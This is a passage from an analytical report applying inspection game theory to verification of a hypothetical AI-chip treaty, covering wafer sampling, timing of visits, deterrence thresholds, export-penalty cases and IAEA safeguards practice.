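Watching hardly matters with only two visits, because most months have no visit anyway, but with six visits it determines whether a violation is profitable.

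The formula for the inspection probability contains neither k nor the rewards, so the inspector can use the same probability whether the operator is starting its first violation or its fifth. This is useful because an inspector that stayed away last month doesn't know whether the operator violated then. The rewards cancel, for example, when two months and one visit remain and the next violation is worth r. Violating now earns the operator (1 − p)r − pbr on average. Waiting earns pr, because the operator can violate safely next month if the visit happens now. Setting these equal gives p = 1/(2 + b), which doesn't depend on r. Von Stengel proves that the result also holds for longer games but offers no intuitive explanation.

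Suppose a game lasts three months with one visit, the operator can violate twice, each success is worth 1 and b = 1. Under the schedule, the inspector comes in each of the first two months with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. An operator that violates in the first two months loses 1 if the visit comes in the first month, breaks even if it comes in the second and gains 2 if it comes in the third, an average gain of 3/4. An operator that waits for the visit and violates in every month after it gains 2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which also averages 3/4.

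All this depends on the penalty growing in proportion to the reward. Von Stengel shows that no other kind of penalty makes the inspector's schedule independent of what it has missed. A chip treaty might well impose the same sanctions whichever batch inspectors found, even if the last batch made a cluster large enough to be useful. If that batch were worth 3 and the penalty stayed at 1, the inspector in the two-month game should visit in the first month with probability 3/7 instead of 1/3. To choose the right probability, the inspector would need to know how far the operator had got, which it can't observe.

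The schedule also changes if the game continues after a violator is caught. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a company with truckloads of toxic waste. Each day it can dump one truckload in a river or dispose of it legally at half the cost of being caught. With 20 truckloads, 20 days and one inspection, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game with b = 1, that probability is 1/21. A violator caught in his game loses all later opportunities, so a much smaller risk is enough to offset the gain from violating. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version the better model for arms control. It also seems right for a fab, where finding one mislabeled wafer would probably bring much closer supervision.

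An inspectorate could avoid the problem of the watching operator by not fixing the number of visits. If it tossed a coin each month in the two-month game, it would still make one visit on average, but an operator that had just seen a visit would face the same risk the next month. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify a frequency of inspection and a public randomizing device instead of a fixed number of visits. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, inspection organizations have only recently become interested in this approach. One drawback is that in some years the inspectorate would have to make more visits than it had budgeted for.

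### Testing every month or visiting now and then

If the illustrative fab's inspection period is one month, it makes 10,000 wafers a month and inspectors test 200 of them. A violator that makes all 100 mislabeled wafers in one month has an 87 percent chance of being caught. If it makes ten a month for ten months, it has an 18 percent chance of being caught each month, and its chance of escaping detection in all ten is 0.817^10, or about 13 percent. The detection probability is again 87 percent because each mislabeled wafer has a 2 percent chance of being tested, whenever the fab makes it.

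The two plans differ in how many wafers the violator has when it is caught. Suppose the wafers can't leave the fab until inspectors finish that month's tests. A violator that makes everything in one month gets either all 100 wafers or none, and 13 on average. One that makes ten a month gets 39 out on average, because it keeps the wafers from the months before it is caught. It is more likely than not to be caught by the fourth month, but if it is caught in that month, it already has 30 wafers, enough for about 1,260 accelerators at 42 working dies per wafer.

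If anything less than 100 wafers is useless to the operator, this makes no difference. If every accelerator has some value, the gradual plan is three times as productive for the same chance of being caught. It also lets the operator stop early if the operator begins to worry. But the gradual plan takes ten months instead of one, which matters to an operator in a race.

Occasional visits reverse the result. Suppose the inspectors come in only two months of the year, chosen at random, and test 1,200 wafers each time. That is the same 2,400 tests a year, but they can test only what is on site, and each month's wafers leave when the month ends. A violator that makes all its mislabeled wafers in one month is nearly certain to be caught if a visit falls in that month, but the chance of this is only one in six. If it makes ten a month for ten months, each visit during that time has a 72 percent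 chance of finding one:

| | 200 tests every month | 1,200 tests on each of two visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mislabeled wafers in one month | 87% | 17% |
| 10 a month for ten months | 87% | 85% |

Making all the wafers in a single burst is therefore much safer for the operator when visits are rare. If the operator sees both visits happen early in the year, it can make the wafers afterward with no risk. The calculation is the same as for filling a few lots with mislabeled wafers when inspectors test whole lots, with months in place of lots.

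Mislabeled wafers are easier to detect the longer they stay in the fab. If inspectors could recognize them on site for three months instead of one, two random visits would detect the burst about 45 percent of the time. A treaty could also require the operator to put a random 2 percent of each month's wafers into sealed storage until the next visit. As long as the operator couldn't influence the selection or tamper with the stored wafers, this would restore the 87 percent detection probability without monthly visits. But inspectors might not discover a violation until months after the other wafers had left the fab.

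### How long a violation can last

Avenhaus models this delay with interim inspections, which are lighter checks made between thorough ones. A thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, so the interim inspections only affect how soon inspectors find it. The violator's gain is proportional to the time before detection.

Suppose there is one interim inspection, at a time t measured as a fraction of the year, and the operator sees it happen. If the operator starts cheating on the first day, the visit ends the violation at t. If it starts just after the visit, it can continue for the remaining 1 − t. The inspector's best choice is therefore the middle of the year, which limits the violation to six months either way. If the visit misses a violation with probability β, the two options are equal when

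(1 − β)t + β = 1 − t, or t = (1 − β)/(2 − β)

With an 87 percent detection probability, the inspection should come after about 5.6 months, and the violation lasts 6.4 months on average. If inspections always detect a violation, Avenhaus and Krieger's results give an average duration of 1/(k + 1) of the year for k interim inspections, so three inspections reduce it to three months.

The inspector does better if the operator can't see the visit. The inspector can then pick a random date in the first 63 percent of the year, favoring later dates. If the visit always detects a violation already under way, a violation lasts 1/e of the year on average, or about 4.4 months. The penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable also falls, from half the value of a full year's undetected violation to 37 percent of it.

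In the illustrative fab, a violator making ten mislabeled wafers a month would get about 60 if it could observe a single, fully reliable interim inspection, and about 44 if it couldn't. Hiding a visit from a fab's operator would be difficult because inspectors have to enter the building. Remote checks, such as a random selection from images of every wafer, might be easier to hide. The model also assumes that a visit can reveal a violation that began earlier. This is reasonable if the operator is still making mislabeled wafers, but not if it made them all in a single month and shipped them before the inspectors arrived.

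### When detection comes too late

Some models treat late detection as no detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines the critical time as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation and still meet the aims of the agreement. Avenhaus and Krieger trace the idea to the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. They divide the year into periods equal to the critical time, and a violation at the start of a period is detected in time only if inspectors come at the end of that period. Dresher's game is a model of this kind, so each month in the examples above represents one critical time. Inspectors can be sure of timely detection only if they visit in every period, which would require 52 visits a year for a critical time of a week and two for a critical time of six months.

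For chips, the critical time depends on where inspectors are allowed to go. Once a mislabeled wafer leaves for a packaging plant, sampling in the fab can't find it. If the operator can ship finished wafers within days, inspectors confined to the fab have only the production time plus those few days. If packaging and installing the accelerators took, say, another two months, inspectors with access to packaging plants would have that time as well, but they would miss wafers sent to an undeclared plant.

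Controlling when wafers leave the fab may be simpler. If the treaty barred wafers from leaving until inspectors had tested that month's sample, the 87 percent detection probability would apply before the operator had a single usable chip. Customers of honest fabs would wait up to a month longer. Testing smaller batches every week would shorten the wait and need the same number of tests, but inspectors or their equipment would have to be on site almost all the time.

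Late detection would still have some value under a chip treaty. An undeclared accelerator has to run for a long time to be useful, and other governments could look for the data center or impose sanctions while it was running. The critical-time model therefore suits the wafers' escape from the fab, while the interim-inspection model, in which the cheater's gain grows steadily, better describes what happens afterward.

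### Small losses in the accounts

When inspectors rely on accounts that contain errors, the timing of a diversion affects how easily they can detect it. In nuclear material accountancy, an operator can take everything in one period and leave one large discrepancy, or take a little in each period and leave several small ones that look like measurement error.

Avenhaus and Zamir give the solution for an operator that needs a fixed total and doesn't care when it is detected. With normally distributed errors and a given rate of false alarms, the inspector should add up the discrepancies from all the periods and test only the total. The intermediate inventories then cancel out. If M is the amount taken, σ the standard deviation of the total and z the number of standard deviations that triggers an alarm, the detection probability is

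Φ(M/σ − z)

The probability of detection depends only on the total diverted, so the operator can't improve its chances by changing the timing. In equilibrium, the operator spreads the diversion over the periods, taking more where the discrepancy contributes more to the error in the total. When the periods are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, it takes the same amount in each. If it took everything in one period, the inspector could do better by examining that period alone.

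A fab's wafer counts have almost no error, but its reported yields do. Suppose the illustrative fab openly makes accelerators on 1,000 of its 10,000 wafers each month. At 42 working dies per wafer, it should report about 42,000. Let the inspectors' forecast have a standard error of 700 dies, independent from month to month, and let the operator hide 4,200 working dies during the year, as many as 100 full wafers would provide. The inspectors can test each month's report separately or wait and test the year's total, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the year in either case:

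| What the operator hides | Twelve monthly tests | One test of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 dies in one month | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 350 dies every month | 18% | 53% |

The monthly tests are excellent at detecting the burst but nearly useless against the gradual plan. The yearly test is mediocre against both, but no test with the same false-alarm rate has more than a 53 percent chance of catching an operator that hides 350 dies every month. Real yields also drift for months at a time, which would make the errors in the total larger than in this example and the gradual plan even harder to detect.

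Avenhaus and Zamir found exceptions when the accounts are much less precise for one of two periods than for the other. If the errors in the two periods are also negatively correlated, there can be another equilibrium in which the operator takes everything in the less precise period. For a fab, the less precise period might be the first months of a new product, when nobody knows what yield to expect.

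Waiting for the yearly total also rules out early detection. When Avenhaus and Zamir added a penalty to the inspector's payoff for material already taken in the first of two periods, the inspector sometimes raised an alarm after that period. The operator responded by taking less at the start. In one set of numerical results, the share taken in the first period fell from 50 to 32 percent as the penalty rose, while the chance of escaping detection fell only from 61 to 60 percent. The operator could also abandon its plan after the first period if the accounts looked suspicious, but it never did in the equilibrium they calculated.

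## The detection probability needed to deter

Whether the illustrative fab's 87 percent detection probability deters the operator depends on what the operator gains if the inspectors miss the violation (d) and what it loses if they find it (b).

### Comparing the gain with the loss

The operator's expected payoff from cheating is (b + d)β − b, where β is the chance of a miss, and its payoff from complying is zero. Cheating is therefore the worse choice when β is less than b/(b + d). Since the detection probability is 1 − β, this is the same as

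detection probability > d/(b + d)

The fraction on the right is the deterrence threshold. Avenhaus writes the condition as β < 1/(1 + d/b), which shows more clearly that only the ratio of gain to loss matters. An analyst therefore needs to judge only how many times larger one is than the other, not the value of either.

The table gives the threshold for four ratios, with the number of wafers that inspectors would have to test in the illustrative fab to reach it:

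| Gain divided by loss | Deterrence threshold | Wafers to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 69 |
| 9 | 90% | 227 |
| 99 | 99% | 448 |

An inspectorate that aimed for a 90 percent detection probability everywhere would test 227 wafers. Ten of those tests would be enough to deter an operator with ten times as much to lose as to gain, but even all 227 would not deter one with 99 times as much to gain as to lose. The 200 tests in the running example deter any operator whose gain is less than about 6.6 times its loss.

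Below the threshold, extra tests catch more violations but don't prevent any. Real operators probably won't all respond at exactly this threshold, because they have to estimate the detection probability and some will get it wrong. Similarly, according to an account of nuclear safeguards that the IAEA published in the early 1980s, safeguards must create a substantial risk of detection, and states must believe that they do.

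The number of tests rises slowly with the stakes. Substituting the threshold into the sample-size formula gives, approximately,

n ≈ (N/r) × ln(1 + d/b)

where ln is the natural logarithm, N the number of wafers and r the number mislabeled. In the illustrative fab N/r is 100. Doubling the gain from nine times the loss to 18 times adds only about 60 tests. Estimates of d and b can therefore be quite rough and still be useful for choosing a sample size.

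### What export violators pay

No chip treaty exists from which to take real values of b, but US export law gives some idea of how much governments fine chip companies for breaking rules. *Penalties*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the bureau's current maximum fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

A company that pays a fine may still keep its profit from the sale. Its expected payoff from cheating is then the gain minus the fine multiplied by the detection probability, so cheating loses money when

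detection probability > gain / fine

This is the earlier threshold with b equal to the fine minus the gain. If the gain is larger than the fine, b is negative and the violator profits even when detection is certain, so no inspection can deter the violation.

Two large cases from 2026 show how much the fine can vary relative to the value of the sales. In February, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the roughly $126 million in equipment it had shipped to China without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes this as the legal maximum. In June, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of its $72 million in sales of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Bureau's *Robert Bosch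 GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

An older case involves a company that runs chip fabs. Manufacturing Dive reports that in 2024 GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for shipping $17.1 million worth of wafers to a Chinese company. Assume, for illustration, that 40 percent of each sale was profit:

| Company | Sales | Fine | Threshold if it keeps the profit | Threshold if it also forfeits the profit |
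|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 20% | 17% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 80% | 44% |
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | none | 93% |

In the last column, a company that is caught pays the fine and gives up the profit, so b is the whole fine and the threshold is gain/(gain + fine). Forfeiture makes little difference when the fine is large. When the fine is small, forfeiture makes deterrence possible, because a violator that can't keep the profit always loses money if caught. Without forfeiture, GlobalFoundries would have come out ahead after paying its fine with any profit margin above 3 percent.

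Bosch's actual margin was much lower than 40 percent. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* puts the pre-tax profit at $11.4 million, about 16 percent of sales, which lowers the threshold from 80 percent to 32 percent. Bosch also agreed to give up this profit, but the government suspended most of the payment and credited the remaining amount, roughly $3.6 million, against the fine, so the total stayed at about $36 million.

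Bosch also reported itself, so it might have paid a very different fine if investigators had found the sales first. With the maximum fine of twice the value of the sales, the detection probability needed to deter would have been only 8 percent. A discount for confessing encourages violators to come forward, but the fine that matters for deterrence is the one imposed on violators who are caught without confessing.

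Neither company seems to have weighed the profit against the risk in this way. Applied Materials sent partly built machines to South Korea for final assembly and believed that this put the machines outside the US rules, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The Justice Department found that Bosch's compliance staff were poorly prepared to advise on the rule the company broke. Clear instructions would do more than heavier fines to prevent such mistakes, although heavier fines do give companies a reason to hire better compliance staff. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training has slowed while penalties have risen.

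A violator can also lose more than the fine. The bureau can deny its export privileges, which makes it illegal for the violator to deal in any goods under US export rules and for other businesses to deal with it in those goods. Executives can go to prison for up to 20 years. If a ban had cost Applied Materials another $1 billion, its threshold at a 40 percent margin would have been 4 percent instead of 20. The bureau did impose a three-year ban on the company, but suspended it on condition that the company kept to the settlement.

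Peters (2026), the official in charge of enforcement, told a congressional subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors." The formula suggests that the maximum fine would be enough if violators expected to pay it often. Even if a sale were pure profit, a fine of twice its value would deter any seller who expected a better than even chance of having to pay. If current fines don't deter violators, then either the chance of detection is low or most violators expect to pay much less than the maximum.

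Both are probably true. Peters says that his office's resources are "spread thin" and that violators exploit this. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls maximum fines uncommon. If violators typically paid half the maximum, the detection probability needed to deter them would double from 20 to 40 percent.

The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the transaction, which would halve the detection probability needed to deter anyone who would pay the maximum. BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026) lists the bill as introduced in June and still in committee. A House version dates from the previous November, when the Office of Congressman Keith Self promised "real, not symbolic, consequences" in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The fine in the GlobalFoundries case was symbolic,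 but it was far below the existing maximum, so a higher maximum would not have changed it.

The total an agency collects in penalties doesn't show how well it deters, since an agency that deterred everyone would collect nothing. Torres Trade Law reports that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. It also quotes the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that too many companies had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business." Higher fines should change that view, but the total could also have risen because of more violations, better detection or one very large case.

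### When a detected violation goes unpunished

The threshold so far assumes that the operator loses b whenever a violation is detected. But an international inspectorate can only report what it finds, and other governments then decide whether to act. In the early 1980s, the IAEA warned that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that didn't expect effective sanctions to follow.

Let s be the probability that other governments punish a violation once inspectors have found it. If the operator keeps its chips when they don't, an unpunished detection is worth as much to it as a miss. The expected payoff from cheating is then d − s(b + d) multiplied by the detection probability, and the threshold becomes

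d / (s(b + d))

This is the old threshold divided by s. Suppose the operator's gain equals its loss and governments punish 60 percent of detected violations (s = 0.6). The threshold rises from 50 percent to 83 percent, and the inspectors in the illustrative fab need 177 tests instead of 69. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold rises from 90 percent to 150 percent, so the operator would still cheat even if inspectors tested all 10,000 wafers.

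Confiscation helps here too. If inspectors hold the wafers in the fab until they have finished testing, an operator that they catch loses the chips even if no government imposes sanctions. An unpunished detection is then worth nothing to it, leaving aside the cost of making the wafers, and the threshold is

d / (d + sb)

This threshold is below 100 percent whenever s and b are above zero. If s is 60 percent, the threshold is 62.5 percent when the gain equals the loss, which takes 98 tests, and about 94 percent when the gain is nine times the loss, which takes 273. A rule that keeps wafers on site therefore makes deterrence much less dependent on what other governments do later. Some dependence remains because an operator that lost only its wafers could try again.

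The IAEA had little confidence in collective sanctions because it judged that those against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective. The agency's own powers are modest. Its board can report a violation to the United Nations, suspend assistance, ask for the return of material the agency has supplied and suspend the state's membership privileges. The IAEA expected the individual reactions of other states to matter more, but observed that states are very reluctant to say in advance what they would do.

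That reluctance can weaken deterrence. If a treaty listed its sanctions, an operator could at least estimate b. Without a list, a government tempted to cheat can persuade itself that s is small, and inspectors can't correct that impression by testing more wafers. But if governments failed to impose a listed sanction, everyone would lower their estimate of s from then on.

### If the operator chooses how much to cheat

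An operator that isn't sure of getting away with 100 mislabeled wafers could try 30. Suppose each wafer is worth v to the operator, so r undetected wafers are worth vr, and the operator loses all its mislabeled wafers if inspectors find any of them. Suppose also that the penalty b is the same for 100 mislabeled wafers as for one. The smallest violation is then the hardest to deter, even though a fixed penalty might seem to favor large ones.

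To see why, consider an operator that already plans to mislabel r wafers and is thinking of adding one more. The extra wafer matters only if the inspectors miss the first r, because otherwise they catch the operator anyway. In that case there is a 2 percent chance that they test the extra wafer, which costs the operator b and also the vr that it would have gained from the others. There is a 98 percent chance that they don't, and the operator gains v. Adding the wafer is worthwhile when

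0.98v > 0.02(b + vr)

The left side is the same for every wafer, while the right side grows with r because the operator has more to lose in a larger violation. If the first wafer isn't worth the risk, no later one is. An inspection plan that deters a single mislabeled wafer therefore deters every larger violation, but a plan that deters mislabeling 100 wafers may not deter mislabeling one. The 2 percent chance is approximate, and the exact chance rises very slightly as r grows, which strengthens the argument.

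Setting r to zero shows that 200 tests deter every violation if the penalty is worth at least 49 wafers. If the penalty is smaller, the operator keeps adding wafers until r reaches about 49 − b/v. Suppose the penalty is worth only 20 wafers. The last column measures the expected payoff in wafers, with the penalty deducted:

| Wafers mislabeled | Deterrence threshold | Detection probability | Expected payoff |
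|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | +0.6 |
| 10 | 33% | 18% | +4.5 |
| 29 | 59% | 44% | +7.3 |
| 60 | 75% | 70% | +3.7 |
| 100 | 83% | 87% | −4.2 |

The inspectors deter the violation they planned for, but the operator makes 29 mislabeled wafers instead and has a better than even chance of keeping them. To deter even one mislabeled wafer, the inspectors would have to test more than 1 wafer in 21, or at least 477 in all.

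A goal quantity changes this if it matches what the operator needs. If the operator has no use for fewer than 100 wafers, the violations in the first four rows of the table carry a risk of punishment and no gain, so the smallest violation worth making is 100 wafers. Inspectors can deter it with 177 tests instead of 477, and by the argument above, those tests also deter any larger violation.

For a bomb, such a minimum does exist. For AI chips it is much less clear, since 29 wafers would still yield about 1,200 working accelerators. If the operator values these in proportion to their number, setting the goal quantity at 100 wafers doesn't make 29 any less attractive. It only means that the other governments have decided to tolerate that much. They might reasonably do so, but they should know they are making this choice.

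They would also have to specify the period in which the operator could make its 29 wafers. An operator that made 29 in each of four inspection periods would have 116 if the inspectors kept missing them. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA applies its goal to a whole accounting period, and its glossary calls small diversions that add up to a significant quantity within that period "protracted diversion."

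Penalties that grow with the violation don't solve the problem of small violations. If the penalty is a fixed multiple of the gain, the detection probability needed to deter is the same for every violation size, but one mislabeled wafer is still much harder to find than 100. With 200 tests, a penalty worth 15 percent of the gain is enough to deter an operator from mislabeling 100 wafers, but the penalty has to be 49 times the gain to deter mislabeling one.

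A minimum fine would help. US export law has something close to this, because the maximum fine per violation is at least $374,474, even for a small sale. A seller with a 40 percent margin would gain $4,000 on a $10,000 sale, and the maximum fine would deter that sale if the chance of detection were above about 1 percent. For a $1 million sale, the threshold at the maximum fine is 20 percent. But the bureau may charge less than the maximum, and officials may hesitate to impose $374,474 for a small sale. Governments might be similarly unwilling to impose full sanctions on a state over a single wafer.

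### What a state gains and loses

For a company, d is roughly a profit, but for a government it is harder to say what d would be. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 4,200 working accelerators on 100 mislabeled wafers would cost $105 million, which is not enough to make a large government break a major treaty. A government would break the treaty because it could not otherwise get more chips at any price, and because of what it hoped to do with them.

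That value depends on what other states have. If everyone else complies, a few thousand hidden accelerators could give one government a capability its rivals lack. If it suspects its rivals are cheating too, it may want the same accelerators just to keep up. So d could rise when trust in the treaty falls, even though the chips are the same. It could also be close to zero if the accelerators are too few to make a strategic difference.

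The loss is no easier to estimate. Besides sanctions, a violator risks the collapse of the treaty, which would free its rivals from their limits. A government that signed mainly to restrain the others would regard this as a serious loss, but one that already wanted to leave the treaty would not. According to the IAEA's account, sanctions can be expected to vary with the offender's geopolitical situation. A state with some of the world's most advanced fabs would be in a strong position, because it could threaten to withhold chips from any country that punished it.

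Complying and cheating may not be the only options either. According to the IAEA, the risk of detection should be high enough that a state determined to get nuclear weapons would prefer some other route to secret diversion, such as giving three months' notice and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a more modest aim than keeping the state in compliance. Suppose that, relative to compliance, an undetected violation is worth 9 to the state, a detected one is worth −1, and open withdrawal is worth 3. If β is the probability that a violation goes undetected, cheating beats withdrawal only if 10β − 1 is more than 3. A 60 percent detection probability is therefore enough to stop the cheating, compared with 90 percent if withdrawal were impossible. The state then withdraws instead of complying, but other governments are better off than if it had cheated in secret, because they know what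 it is doing and can respond.

Since nobody knows d or b, one approach is to plan for the highest plausible ratio of d to b. If analysts' estimates of d/b for the illustrative fab ran from 1 to 99, testing 448 wafers would be enough for any ratio in that range. That is more than six times the 69 needed at the low end, but still less than 5 percent of the fab's wafers. Uncertainty about punishment is more serious, because if the operator can keep its chips after a detection and s is below the original threshold, no sample is large enough to deter it.

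### How the IAEA set detection targets

The IAEA based its targets on estimates from technical advisers rather than deriving them from gains and losses. Its model agreement with states set the aim of timely detection but gave no numbers. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency left those to a standing group of advisers, which decided that it needed four figures: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. In 1977 the group submitted estimates for all four as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

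The working goal at the time was a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, though inspectors adjusted this to the size and type of plant. The significant quantity and the detection time could draw on the physics of a bomb and the time needed to make one, but nothing comparable fixes the detection probability. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* accepts the first two as established and notes that detection probabilities are still open to some interpretation. It then examines how inspectors with fixed manpower can achieve the highest detection probability across several plants, which avoids the need to choose a target.

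The IAEA now sets its detection targets state by state. Its 2022 glossary calls such a target a "technical objective performance target" and gives the example of a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. To decide where to direct their effort, analysts work out every plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a weapon. The glossary specifies that they consider what the state could do technically, without judging its intentions.

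Any detection target still depends on an assumption about a state's payoffs. Under the threshold formula, a target of 1 − β deters only states whose ratio of gain to loss is below (1 − β)/β. For the IAEA's low level of 20 percent, that ratio is 1/4, so it deters only states with more than four times as much to lose as to gain. The medium level of 50 percent deters only states with more to lose than to gain. The high level of 90 percent deters states with up to nine times as much to gain as to lose, and a target of 95 percent raises this to 19 times. A chip inspectorate could make the assumption explicit by publishing the ratio next to the target, although governments might be reluctant to negotiate over it.

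The goal quantity can affect the sample size more than the target detection probability does. Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, because a state with good designs could make a bomb from much less material. Cutting the illustrative fab's goal quantity by the same factor, to 12 or 13 wafers, would increase the sample needed for a 90 percent target from 227 to about 1,700. With the original goal quantity, raising the target to 99 percent would increase the sample only to 448.

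Mullen and Reardon (1981) found a similar pattern in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, which modeled plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. They varied seven factors, including measurement quality and the false-alarm probability. Three factors affected the cost of inspection most: the amount of material passing through the plant, the goal quantity and the target detection probability. The sample-size formula for a fab uses the same three factors. The sample size is roughly proportional to the fab's output and inversely proportional to the goal quantity, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

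Inspectorates can also miss their targets. Cochran reports that the IAEA inspected less often than its goals called for because of limited resources and resistance from member countries. An operator deciding whether to cheat would consider the inspections that take place, not those planned. If a chip inspectorate planned 227 tests in the illustrative fab but had the staff for only 69, the detection probability would be 50 percent, and an operator with twice as much to gain as to lose would cheat.

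## Announcing the inspection plan, and the problem of false alarms

An operator decides whether to cheat based on the inspections it expects. An inspector can therefore sometimes prevent cheating by announcing its inspection plan, and binding itself to it, before the operator decides whether to comply. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

### Deterring violations or catching them

In the earlier example, the inspector loses 100 units from an undetected violation, 20 from a detected one and 1 from each inspection. An inspection has an 87 percent chance of detecting a violation, and the operator gains as much from undetected cheating as it loses if caught. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector inspects in about 58 percent of periods and the operator cheats in 1.4 percent. The inspector loses an average of 1.44 units per period, of which 0.58 comes from inspections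 and the rest from violations.

Now suppose the inspector commits to visiting the fab at random in just over 58 percent of periods. Cheating is then slightly worse for the operator than complying, so it complies. The inspector makes almost exactly as many visits as before, but its average loss falls from 1.44 units to 0.58. The operator is no worse off, because its average payoff is zero in both cases.

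The committed inspector never catches anyone because its operator doesn't cheat. The uncommitted inspector catches a violator about once in 140 periods, so it looks better if judged by catches, even though only its operator cheats. The uncommitted inspector can't deter cheating just by intending to visit often, because the operator knows that an inspector who was sure of compliance would save a unit by staying away.

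The idea comes from economics, where von Stackelberg described in 1934 how a firm can gain by fixing its policy before its competitor does. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) applied it to inspections. Either of two competing firms might lead, but in an inspection only the inspector can. It can announce the probabilities with which it will act, while the other player has already promised to obey the rules and so can't openly threaten to break them. This reasonably describes a state that wants to stay in a treaty, though a state can often openly threaten to leave one.

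Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compared a game in which the inspector and the inspected party choose at the same time with one in which the inspector first announces a strategy and credibly commits to it. The simultaneous game had three possible equilibria, and none of them guaranteed compliance. By announcing and committing to a strategy, the inspector could deter violations with certainty, which generally left both sides better off. This result requires the chance of detection in an inspection to be above a certain threshold. If inspections are too weak to deter violations even when they always take place, announcing them doesn't help.

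Von Stengel extended the result to his game with a limited number of visits that the operator can count. The inspector commits to the same random schedule it would use without commitment, but the operator now complies as long as any visits remain. Suppose there are two months and one visit, the penalty equals the gain, and a detected violation costs the inspector a fifth as much as an undetected one. Without commitment, the operator violates in the first month with probability 5/9. With commitment, it complies in the first month, and the inspector's average loss falls from 0.56 to 0.33 of the cost of an undetected violation.

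The remaining loss arises because the visit falls in the first month one time in three, leaving the second month unguarded. An independent draw each month, like the coin toss described earlier, would deter the operator in both months if the chance of a visit each month were slightly above one half.

Commitment matters when inspecting an honest operator costs the inspector money or risks a false alarm. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that it has no effect in a zero-sum game, and that it seldom changes the equilibrium when the only possible error is missing a violation. A treaty inspectorate with a fixed budget and a perfect test could therefore deter an operator without committing to a plan in advance.

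### What to announce and what to keep secret

The inspector announces how likely a visit is, how many wafers it will test, how it will choose them and what result will count as an alarm, but not which wafers it will pick. If the operator knew which 200 wafers would be tested, it could keep its mislabeled wafers out of that group. Knowing only that the inspector will test 200 wafers chosen by simple random sampling doesn't help it decide where to place them.

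The operator also has to believe the announced probabilities, so it must be able to check the odds of the draw. The operator could file its declaration and let the inspectors seal the carriers. Each side would then write down a number before seeing the other's, and the sum would determine which wafers to test. Neither side could control or predict the draw, and the operator would have evidence that the inspectors had not singled out a particular customer's wafers.

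Sometimes the penalty is high enough to make secrecy unnecessary. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a version of the interim-inspection game in which the inspector makes one interim inspection, unseen by the operator, after the first, second or third quarter of the year. The inspector does best to choose these dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which limits a violation to 11/6 quarters on average. This deters any operator whose penalty is worth more than 11/6 quarters of cheating. If the penalty is worth more than two quarters, the inspector can deter cheating even by announcing a visit in the middle of the year.

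As the penalty rises, more plans deter the operator. Avenhaus and Krieger credit Kilgour with naming the set of plans that deter the "cone of deterrence". The plan with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 deters the operator whenever any plan can, so an inspector that doesn't know the operator's payoffs can safely use it.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit plants that make the most dangerous chemicals, and they also use a published formula to randomly select ordinary chemical plants that could make ingredients for weapons. Sengupta and Hassan, in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe years of argument among the member states over the selection probabilities. The states disagreed about how much the number of plants in a country should count and whether governments should be able to nominate plants. The inspectorate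 changed the formula at least twice, most recently in their account at the start of 2008. Negotiators of a chip treaty should expect similar arguments if the formula is public, because governments will be able to negotiate over it.

The convention also limits inspections to two a year for each plant and, for each state, to three plus 5 percent of its declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 plants can therefore have at most eight inspections a year. After the eighth, it knows that none of these plants will be drawn in the lottery for the rest of the year, which puts it in the same position as von Stengel's operator after the last visit. Limits like these protect companies from harassment, but a chip treaty could protect them nearly as well by limiting the average number of visits over several years, which would leave some chance of another visit in any month.

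Between April 2000 and December 2007, the inspectors made 521 of these random visits and found no violations. We would expect this result if the inspections deterred everyone, if nobody wanted to cheat, or if the inspections were too weak to detect cheating, so we can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

### How false alarms change the threshold

A false alarm is an inspection result that wrongly indicates a violation. Let α be the probability that an inspection of an honest operator produces one, and let f now stand for the operator's resulting loss. In a fab, this loss would include delayed shipments, the work of answering the inspectors' questions, and damage to the operator's reputation with customers.

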